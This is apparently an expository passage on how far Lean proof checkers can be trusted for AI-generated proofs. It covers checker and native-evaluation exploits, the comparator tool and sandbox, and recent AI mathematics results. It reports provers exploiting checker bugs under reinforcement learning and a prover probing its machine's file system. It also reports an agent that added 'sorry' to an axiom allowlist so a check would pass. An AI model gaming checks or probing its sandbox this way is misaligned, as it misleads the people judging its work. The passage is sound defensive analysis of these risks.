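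The kernel does not protect against errors in the theorem's statement, because it has no other version of the statement to compare it with. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line declares that the plus sign on natural numbers stands for multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since 1 × 0 is 0. The file builds without errors, and when Rute printed the theorem in Lean, it was still displayed as 1 + 0 = 0.

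### When the reported verdict is wrong

A kernel can reject only the proofs that reach it. In 2025 a fault in Lean's front end, the software between the user and the kernel, made some unfinished proofs look successful. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, count at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

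*NanoProof* (2026) describes a similar failure in Lean REPL, a tool that lets other programs send Lean a proof one step at a time. An earlier version did not use the kernel to check the result of each step. The NanoProof prover found 12 incorrect proofs of competition problems, which the tool accepted but Lean itself rejects. The prover's developers now check every finished proof directly in Lean.

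Neither prover needed to intend to deceive. Many developers train provers by reinforcement learning, with the checker's verdict as the reward. Rute points out that a model trying millions of things may find a bug by chance and then learn to repeat whatever worked. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous developer of a Lean checking tool, adds that such training encourages models to break the checker without telling anyone.

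GasStationManager proposes adding statements known to be false to the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must be faulty. Developers could also include both a statement and its negation and see whether the model proves both. But if they discard every model caught this way, they may end up with models that have learned to avoid the planted statements. Rute doubts that language models would attempt an obviously false statement, so the planted ones would have to be subtly false.

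GasStationManager also tried having language models read the proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both found the unfinished step in one of the DeepSeek proofs, but both also rejected a different proof that checkers had accepted, because they had trouble following its tactics. Having models read proofs may help find bugs in a checker, but it is not a good replacement for the checker.

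A more serious problem is that a Lean file can run programs while Lean is checking it. Elaborating a command may involve arbitrary computation, including reading and writing files. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Niels Voss warned that a file could in theory install a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs, perhaps disguised as a repair to the installation. A simpler program could use Lean's internal functions to add a theorem to the list of accepted ones without calling the kernel. In both cases the judge can no longer rely on Lean's output, even if the kernel's code has no errors.

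### Native evaluation

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. To prove that a large number is prime, for example, one can write a function that tests for primality, prove that the function is correct, and then run it on that number. The kernel can do the computation itself through definitional equality, but slowly. Native evaluation instead compiles the function to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as a step in the proof. In Lean, the tactic `native_decide` does this.

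Another tactic, `bv_decide`, uses native evaluation internally to prove facts about binary arithmetic. It passes the problem to an outside solver, which returns a certificate that compiled Lean code then checks. The judge therefore has to trust the compiled code but not the solver.

Native evaluation is risky because the compiler receives a function's original recursive definition, while the kernel receives the elaborator's rewritten version. Library authors can also tell the compiler to replace a function with a faster one, often written in C, without proving that the two agree. If the compiler's version and the kernel's version differ on a single input, one can prove by ordinary evaluation that the function returns one value and by native evaluation that it returns another, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

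In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) argues that users of native evaluation are trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", not just the compiler. Voss estimates that Lean contains hundreds of these replacements and thinks it very unlikely that all of them are correct. The manual's developers are less worried about established tactics such as `bv_decide`, whose compiled code is fixed and vetted. This is reasonable for honest users, but an untrusted prover can choose which function to run and on what input, so it can search for a case where the two versions disagree.

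Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported such a disagreement in September 2026. The security company found that one of Lean's built-in text functions behaved differently when compiled, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem without any fault in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Even before the fix, the theorem's list of axioms showed that it relied on native evaluation.

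That list has become more informative. Before version 4.29, every native computation relied on the same general axiom, and the kernel called the compiler while checking the proof. Separate checkers had no access to the compiler, so they could not check these proofs. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that the tactic now runs the computation first and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom stating that one result. The Lean Language Reference describes this as one axiom per native computation.

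In Breitner's example, the old list of axioms for a theorem called `bv_axiomCheck` included `Lean.trustCompiler`. The new list instead has `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, and clicking on this name takes the user to the tactic that added it. Lean's developers removed the old mechanism in version 4.35. The compiled answer is now an explicit assumption, and a separate checker can verify the rest of the proof, but the answer itself is no more reliable than before.

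Rejecting every proof that uses native evaluation is the safest policy, though the judge will reject some proofs of true theorems. GasStationManager found that 11 of the solutions published for Kimina-Prover, another AI prover, used native evaluation, at least one of them only to count the members of a small set.

### The manual's four checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. The check a judge needs depends on who wrote the proof. An honest author is trying to produce a valid proof, though the proof and its tactics may contain mistakes. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is sensible given what reinforcement learning rewards, whatever the model's motives.

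| Check | Added protection | What the judge still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick marks in the editor | Catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics | Library authors are honest, state their theorems correctly and use no unsound axioms |
| Axiom listing | Reveals gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the results the theorem depends on | Library authors are honest and state their theorems correctly |
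| lean4checker | Catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of accepted theorems, and simple attempts to bypass the kernel | Nobody has compromised the machine, corrupted the stored files or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| comparator | Protects against actively malicious proofs and, with several kernels, against a bug in any one of them | The trusted statement is right, the logic is sound, comparator and its sandbox work, and the kernels do not all share a bug |

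The tick marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result with an unfinished proof. Lean users mark a missing proof with `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom, so the command `#print axioms` reveals it. For a finished proof, the command should list at most the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A name containing `_native` indicates native evaluation, and any other name is an axiom that somebody added.

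Lean's users disagree about whether the listing command belongs to the trusted base. Rute regards it as user-interface code that may have bugs, and Voss notes that a file can change how the command behaves. An honest author has no reason to change it, so for honest work the listing is informative and takes little effort.

The third check, lean4checker, reads the stored `.olean` files and runs every definition and proof in them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a program added without a kernel check. But lean4checker assumes the files have the right internal structure, and it runs after the build, when a hostile program may already have taken over the machine. Hanson (2026) considers it "really only good for catching basic environment hacking".

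Lean4checker would also have missed the DeepSeek proofs because, as Rute (2025) explains, the fault kept the theorems out of Lean's records altogether, and nothing was wrong with what remained. The axiom listing would have exposed them, but only through an error for a missing theorem. A judge therefore needs a tool that checks that the expected theorem is present.

The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator whenever a proof may be malicious. Its version 4.29 gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples of high-risk situations, and by version 4.31 the list also included "unaligned AI".

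### How comparator works

Rute proposed an official tool of this kind in May 2025, after the DeepSeek episode. Rob Lewis's autograder and GasStationManager's SafeVerify already existed, but both were unofficial. Rute wanted Lean's developers to treat any false acceptance by the new tool as seriously as a kernel bug. By October, Böving was developing comparator at the non-profit behind Lean, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions (Böving, 2025).

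The judge, or someone the judge trusts, first writes a challenge file containing the statement to prove, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator cannot help check that this statement means what the judge intends. A configuration file names the theorems and lists the permitted axioms. The prover then submits a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the steps that follow.

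1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as text.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any programs in the solution run here, inside the sandbox.
3. It compares the two exports. The named theorems must have identical statements, and every definition that those statements use, directly or indirectly, must be identical too.
4. It checks that the proofs rely only on the permitted axioms.
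5. It runs the whole exported solution through Lean's kernel and any other kernels that the judge has chosen.

The third step defeats Rute's two-line trick. In the challenge, "1 + 0 = 0" refers to ordinary addition, but in the solution it refers to an operation that the prover defined. The formulas look the same on screen, but the exported statements differ, so comparator rejects the solution.

The sandbox limits what a hostile program can do during the build. The Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, which documents Lean's build tool, describes the current version of the sandbox. Programs inside it can read the system's files, but they can write only to the project's build folder and cannot see the user's home directory. They have network access only while Lean fetches the libraries the project needs. The sandbox relies on Linux features, so comparator is safe only on Linux.

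Comparator exports the proof as plain text and reads that instead of loading `.olean` files, which are dangerous to open. Lean loads `.olean` files straight into memory without checking their format, so an attacker could design one that takes over the program reading it.

The judge does not have to build the solution, because comparator can start from an export that someone else made, perhaps on a virtual machine or a much larger computer. This would help with enormous proofs such as Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard could not compile on his own machine. Whoever exports the solution need not be honest, because comparator checks the export itself, whatever source file it came from. The challenge's export, however, has to come from someone the judge trusts.

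With the option `--paranoid`, comparator also requires every other checker that comes with Lean to accept the solution, including some written by independent developers. It reports that the solution passed, that it failed, or that the check could not run. If the check could not run, the judge should accept nothing, just as when a kernel runs out of time.

Lean's August 2026 release, version 4.33, provides some evidence that this design works. Its notes list six fixes for definite or possible soundness bugs. Four did not affect comparator. The other two remained after the export and could have led comparator to accept a false theorem if the judge used only Lean's own kernel.

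Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but write that it does not address the front-end fault in the DeepSeek case. That seems to be a mistake, because comparator looks for each named theorem in the exported solution and would not find one that never reached Lean's records.

Some challenges require the prover to supply an object as well as a proof. A challenge might leave a number undefined and require a proof that it exceeds 37, in which case 38 is a fine answer. Another might require the prover to define a proposition, intended to be either "true" or "false", and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The prover could then define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the equivalence trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover supplies a definition.

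Comparator is also slower than simpler checks. Chris Bailey objected to Rute's proposal, saying that rechecking everything a proof depends on is suitable for a high-profile claim but not for a training loop that tests huge numbers of attempts. Rute suggested using a fast checker during training and a rigorous one for published results. This reduces the harm to outsiders, but the model may still learn to exploit the fast checker. Rigorous checking of published results has begun to spread, and Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation now verifies submissions with comparator.

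### Isabelle and Rocq

Isabelle and Rocq protect users from faulty tactics in much the same way. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a separate program, `rocqchk`, rechecks compiled files much as lean4checker does. Isabelle's `thm_oracles` lists the oracles (functions that create theorems without proof) that a theorem depends on.

Isabelle and Rocq treat compiled code differently. Isabelle's `eval` method runs compiled code and records that the result came from an oracle, so the judge can see that compiled code was used, as in Lean. Rocq's kernel can use compiled code when it tests definitional equality. A proof that relies on this adds no axiom, so the judge cannot detect the use of compiled code with `Print Assumptions`.

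Isabelle files can contain programs in the language ML, and Rocq files can load plugins, so a judge should build untrusted files from either system in a sandbox. The judge can then recheck Rocq's proof terms elsewhere. Rechecking an Isabelle proof means running the untrusted files again, unless the prover has turned on proof recording.

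## AI provers that work against a kernel, from AlphaProof to 2026

Developers of AI provers use kernels either to check attempts during training and search, so that the prover learns from the results, or to check a finished proof that a model found by other means. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, learned from the results of kernel checks. By autumn 2026, many of the best-known AI results came from general-purpose models that first wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and then produced a Lean version.

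### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system learned by reinforcement learning. It attempted problems, and training made attempts like the successful ones more likely.

This needs a very large supply of problems, and people had written few in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate ordinary problems into Lean (autoformalisation). According to Boulay, Moulin and Chai in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, the model turned 1 million informal problems into 80 million formal ones by writing many variations of each. The translation took more computing than the reinforcement learning did. *NanoProof* gives the figures as 100,000 TPU-days for the translation and 80,000 for the learning (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

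Some of the translations were presumably wrong, but this does little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and the kernel can still check whether a file proves it. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could practise even on false ones. However, a bad translation may contain contradictory assumptions. A prover can then get its reward by deriving the contradiction, which is valid reasoning but teaches it to look for loopholes in statements.

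AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the system's developers, compares this to a game in which each move is a tactic. Each position is an unfinished Lean proof with its remaining goals. The search resembles that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

In the earlier example of proving "q and p" from "p and q", the search starts with one goal. The neural network suggests several tactics and Lean runs them. The tactic `exact h.left` fails because `h.left` proves only p, so the search drops that tactic. The tactic `constructor` works and leaves two goals, q and p. The search then picks a promising position, tries tactics there and passes the outcome back up the tree, so that later rounds spend more time on the lines of proof that gave better results.

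Each tactic subtracts one point, so a position's score is minus the number of steps still needed. If a tactic splits a goal, the prover must prove every part, and the search passes back the score of the hardest one. In the example, each of the two goals needs one more tactic and scores −1, so the starting position scores −2. If the network had estimated −1 for one goal and −10 for the other, the starting position would have scored −11. This rule keeps the search from giving a good score to a split that produces nine easy goals and one impossible one.

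At each position, the network predicts which tactics are worth trying and how many steps remain. Successful searches produce better estimates of both, and training the network on those estimates improves later searches.

The part of Lean that runs tactics, not the kernel, responds to each tactic. The kernel checks only the finished proof term. A training system that skips this final check can therefore reward invalid proofs, which is how *NanoProof* came to find its 12 incorrect proofs.

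When a problem was too hard for an ordinary search, AlphaProof generated variants of it, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on these before returning to the original. Nobody had to supply solutions to the variants because Lean could check every attempt. According to *NanoProof*, this stage took about 500 TPU-days per problem, the equivalent of 250 chips running for two days.

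AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Google DeepMind reported that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

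People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof had trained on millions of machine translations, but in the contest a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem. The human translators were therefore responsible for the first of the four premises, that the formal statement matches what the judge means.

### What a reward for acceptance teaches

A prover trained against a kernel receives a reward for a mistake only if the kernel, or the software that reports its result, has a fault, whereas a human judge also rewards convincing mistakes. Training reinforces a mistake that gets through this way just as it would a correct proof.

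Let π(*F*) be the probability that the prover writes the file *F* when asked to prove a given statement, and let *a*(*F*) be 1 if the checker accepts the file and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected reward:

*J* = Σ π(*F*) · *a*(*F*), summed over all files *F*.

The formula does not include whether *F* is a valid proof, so if the checker accepts a proof file and an exploit file, training makes both more likely.

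The danger is greatest on hard problems. Suppose a prover finds an exploit once in a million attempts. On an easy problem, which it solves with a valid proof once in ten attempts, the exploit accounts for about one in 100,000 rewards. On a hard problem, which it solves with a valid proof once in ten million attempts, the exploit accounts for ten in eleven.

A prover would also learn an exploit more quickly than an ordinary proof technique, because the same trick would earn a reward on every problem. Induction helps with only some problems, but a fault that lets the prover prove a contradiction lets it prove any statement. AlphaProof's scoring would have made this worse because it favored shorter proofs, and a trick that finishes any proof in one or two steps would outscore almost every valid one.

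*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a benchmark of open problems written in Lean. It counts a solution as successful if Lean's kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms, "subject to the soundness of the kernel itself". A footnote refers to a kernel exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed.

So far the concern is mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to, apart from publicity stunts that only made it look that way. AI models can find such bugs, though, and helped uncover a spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Breitner's experience is reassuring about deliberate attacks by agents, but less so about training, where a prover can hit on a bug by accident.

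Provers have used their tools in ways their developers did not intend. *h1* (2026) reports that its Lean prover, during tests, tried to explore the computer's file system through its connection to Lean. The developers had already isolated the machine from the internet and from existing solutions. They then told the model about the isolation so that it would stop wasting its budget on such attempts.

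### From steering a search to certifying a result

Provers after AlphaProof relied more on language models that can plan a proof in words. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes several of them. Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, combines tree search in Lean with a separate informal reasoning process, and it reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

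DeepMind's own successor to AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus, appeared in May 2026. According to a timeline published by Lean, it autonomously proved nine Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nexus starts from a Lean file in which people have marked the parts it may edit. As *h1* explains, some of these parts hold the proof, while others hold a value inside the statement, such as whether the conjecture is true or false. Nexus cannot edit anything else, so it can refute a conjecture instead of proving it, but it cannot change what the conjecture says.

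According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Nexus keeps a population of proof sketches and rates each one. It needs the ratings to compare unfinished proofs, because a kernel would reject a nearly complete sketch and a hopeless one alike. The final proof must have no gaps, and Lean must accept it. Experts reviewed the formal statements and proofs, and mathematicians found some of the failed sketches useful for understanding the problems. The successes were concentrated in a few areas of mathematics.

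*Formal Conjectures* puts the cost of running a development version of Nexus at up to $100 per problem, which is cheap by the standards of research. Cost comparisons between provers need some care, because *h1* follows the Nexus developers in reporting only the cost of successful attempts.

General-purpose models went further and searched for the argument without Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September the company's agents took about 88 hours to find a proof, and a different model then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

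The two stages can also be further apart. *LeanMarathon* (2026) used agents to formalise two finished papers on Erdős problems, whose proofs AI had helped to discover. The agents received the text of each paper and a separate file with the target statements, so they could not choose easier ones. They formalised all seven target theorems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. The developers argue that formalisation matters most for proofs of this kind, because an AI's prose does not guarantee that its argument is correct.

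Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver translates a problem into Lean and proves it there, after which human mathematicians write the explanation. Its developers have sometimes run it unattended on an open problem for about 24 hours and received a complete formal proof.

If a kernel supplies the reward, any fault in it can change the prover's later behaviour. If it only certifies finished results, a fault affects only the proofs that happen to use it, and the final check can be slower and stricter. The two roles are not fully separate, though, because a general model may have learned from Lean's verdicts earlier in its training, and the agents that write the Lean version run Lean repeatedly and repair whatever it rejects.

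A model that repairs a proof while translating it into Lean can change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. They asked the model to write this argument as Lean code that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance to mean that the original proof was correct would have been mistaken.

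Such silent repairs are harmless, and even welcome, if a judge only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but they matter if the judge wants to rely on the written paper, for instance by reusing one of its lemmas.

### What Lean checked in the main results of 2026

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of its Astra model. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that each came with a manuscript, a walkthrough of the reasoning and a Lean certificate. The Lean proofs were complete. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. Elsewhere in the release, `sorry` appears only in the challenge files for comparator. A human audit later examined the separate question of whether the ten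 formal statements match the conjectures in the titles.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalised known mathematics. The run began on 7 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, and the company announced the result in early September. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that the code follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. It covers only prime exponents of 17 or more, and an earlier formalisation by other people covers the smaller odd primes. The theorem relies on Lean's three standard axioms. The code passed when Buzzard ran comparator on it, and Anthropic reports that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

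Hardly anyone had doubted the theorem. Buzzard was 99.9 per cent sure of it beforehand, and he concludes that the work contains "essentially nothing" new mathematically. It matters because it shows how much agents can now formalise. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the Prove2Me platform used for the run, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems. The platform arranges these in a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, so agents can work on different branches at once. Here the kernel is useful to the provers themselves, because an agent can build on another agent's lemma without reading or trusting its proof.

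The Navier–Stokes result, announced on 8 September, was new mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. The group of OpenAI agents that found the answer had around 10,000 working at once and produced some 130 billion tokens of output, over 20 times as much as the Anthropic run on Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This settles the problem in the negative by establishing two of the four statements that the official formulation would accept as a solution. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

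The Lean proof certifies this theorem but not every claim in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in Lean requires *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker result.

The difference comes from the method of proof. Both versions break the function into waves with frequencies *k* and add up their contributions. The paper uses the fact that the sum of 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ is finite in two dimensions, while the Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem, so the weaker bound must be enough. Elsewhere, the Lean bound involves a quantity missing from the paper's bound, and neither clearly implies the other.

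Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review, because Lean has checked a different proof of the same theorem. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Their warning about the paper is fair, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was far larger, with 722 manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and presented solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of these and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. Each result took roughly as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

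Less than half of this work came with formal proofs. The Xena Project found some Lean code with around 45 per cent of the papers, and Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 per cent. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and the Xena Project suspects that the company published before some formalisations were finished.

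OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the Xena Project. This is only weak statistical evidence that formal proofs catch such errors, because about 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, and three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17). If all three papers failed because of one shared mistake, the evidence is even weaker. A better reason to expect formal proofs to catch these errors is that a kernel would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign. But a Lean certificate covers only the theorem it states, and the prose beside it could still contain a similar error.

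Anyone judging the October release therefore had to sort the papers before trusting any. Papers without Lean code needed a referee, as they always had, while for the rest someone had to find out which theorem the code proved and run the checks. By 12 November, more than a month after the release, the Xena Project noted that nobody had yet done this systematically, although nothing suggested that the checks would fail.

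Within a day of the release of the Riemann hypothesis proof, volunteers had carried out the checks that most of the October papers still lacked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the procedure. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The volunteers wrote a short file containing only the statement and depending only on Mathlib, where experts had vetted the definition long before. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Lean's official kernel and several independent ones, including two with formal proofs of their own correctness, then accepted the export.

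The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Torres describes Alpöge's claim as the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions, so the communities' statement confirms less than he announced. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and guided it as an expert, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof has no written version, so a reader has only the formal statement to examine. As Torres notes, the objection of Bastounis and colleagues therefore does not apply, since there is no text for the Lean code to disagree with.

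In December, published claims again went beyond what had been formally proved. OpenAI posted six papers, dated 4 December, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

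## Axioms and the consistency of the logic

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. The second of the four premises is that the logic proves only truths, and the judge needs reasons to believe this from outside the proof assistant.

### How one bad axiom proves everything

An axiom is a statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof. A Lean user can add one in a single line:

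```
axiom bad : False
theorem oops : 2 = 5 := bad.elim
```

The first line declares a constant `bad` of type False, which gives False a proof. The second line uses that proof to show that 2 equals 5. Deriving something from a member of an inductive type requires handling each of the type's constructors. False has none, so `bad.elim` has no cases to handle and can prove any statement. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual, which has a similar example, warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

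Most bad axioms would be less obvious. Suppose an axiom states P, and the library contains a proof of "not P". In Lean, "not P" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of False, so applying it to the axiom gives the same result as `bad`.

The manual's other example is an axiom that a competent programmer might add in good faith. In many programming languages, a function that works on lists of any type can only reorder, drop or repeat the elements, because it cannot inspect them. Applying such a function *f* and then changing every element with a function *g* therefore gives the same result as applying *g* first. As an axiom in Lean, this principle leads to a contradiction, because Lean's classical logic allows an *f* that empties a list of natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. The contradiction appears with a one-element list of some other type and a *g* that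 turns its element into the number 42. Applying *g* first gives *f* a list of numbers, which it empties. When *f* is applied first, it leaves the list unchanged, and *g* then turns it into [42]. The axiom implies that the empty list equals [42], which is false.

### Lean's three standard axioms

Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms, which Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains in detail.

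- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. For example, "P or False" equals P, so either can replace the other in any statement.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same. If only remainders on division by 7 matter, 4 and 11 should count as one object. Lean can form the new type without an axiom, but it needs this one to prove that 4 and 11 become equal in it.
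- Choice (`Classical.choice`) takes a proof that a type has a member and returns a member. The proof may give no clue about how to find one, so Lean cannot run definitions that use choice to produce data.

Together these axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition *p* is either true or false. This result is known as Diaconescu's theorem. Let *U* be the set of propositions *x* for which "*x* is True, or *p* holds", and let *V* be the set for which "*x* is False, or *p* holds". Neither set is empty, so the axiom of choice gives a member *u* of *U* and a member *v* of *V*. By definition, either *p* holds, or *u* is True and *v* is False and so they differ. But if *p* held, every proposition would belong to both sets, so *U* and *V* would be the same set and choice would give the same member for each. So if *u* and *v* differ, *p* is false.

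Few mathematicians object to any of this, and most Lean developments use all three axioms. In a typical count, *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) lists 175 declarations, of which 154 depend on all three and 11 on none.

### The placeholder and the axiom listing

The placeholder `sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a member of any type. The axiom makes the logic inconsistent because it can prove any proposition, including a false one, but honest authors use `sorry` to leave a gap and carry on with the rest of the proof. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` without an error, so *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, does not count a successful build as evidence that a prover has filled a gap.

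The command `#print axioms` gives these results for some of the examples so far.

| Theorem | Axioms listed |
|---|---|
| "p and q" implies "q and p" | none |
| "P or False" equals P | `propext` |
| P or not P | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` |
| 2 = 5, proved as above | `bad` |
| Any theorem with a gap in its proof | `sorryAx`, and any others it uses |

Developers can run this check automatically. The build for *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) fails unless all 6,709 declarations in its main part use only the three standard axioms.

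An automatic check is only useful if the prover cannot change it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large formalisation by AI agents, in which the build compared each main theorem's axioms with an expected list. One agent, whose job was to repair a failing build, added `sorry` to the expected list so that the check would pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the developers recorded no other case. The agent may only have been trying to fix the build, but its change would still have misled the judge. Comparator avoids this problem by having the judge write the list of permitted axioms.

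An axiom listing does not show every assumption. The same project at one point turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis of its theorem, which removed it from the listing but left it visible in the statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a shortcut hidden in a definition does not appear in the listing either, because it changes the statement's meaning.

### The 19 rejected proofs

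Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on the placeholder `sorry`. The figures come from *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which tested a form of tree search with three small provers on four benchmarks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced the 44 proofs, making 128 attempts at each of 659 university competition problems from the PutnamBench benchmark. The search favoured approaches whose proofs compiled and did not contain `sorry`.

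Vamshi and Yang then added `#print axioms` to every compiled proof and reran it. The 19 rejected proofs depended on the placeholder `sorryAx`, even though `sorry` appeared nowhere in them. The cause was the same front-end fault behind the unfinished DeepSeek proofs of 2025. It involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem and can leave a gap without reporting it. In the cases Rute described, the theorem was missing from Lean's records, but here it was present and `#print axioms` listed `sorryAx`.

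| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

At 128 attempts, the audit removed 43 per cent of the proofs found by tree search and 44 per cent of those found by independent attempts. Because these rates are so close, tree search produced more bogus proofs mainly because it produced more proofs overall. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the bogus proofs to the search either.

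The audit also reversed a ranking. Under the same search, DeepSeek's prover had solved 44 problems to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's 36, but after the audit its count fell to 25 while Goedel-Prover's stayed at 36. No successful proof by Goedel-Prover or by the third model, a version of Kimina-Prover, depended on `sorryAx` on any of the four benchmarks. The cheating rate of 19 in 44 therefore describes one model on one benchmark with an old version of Lean, not AI provers in general. A single command was enough to detect every case.

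### How much the logics assume

A proof that passes this audit still depends on the three standard axioms and on the rules of Lean's type theory. In *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, Ho (2024) asked other Lean users whether anyone had shown that these are consistent together, wanting an answer for sceptics. The reply cited Mario Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis, which compares Lean with set theory.

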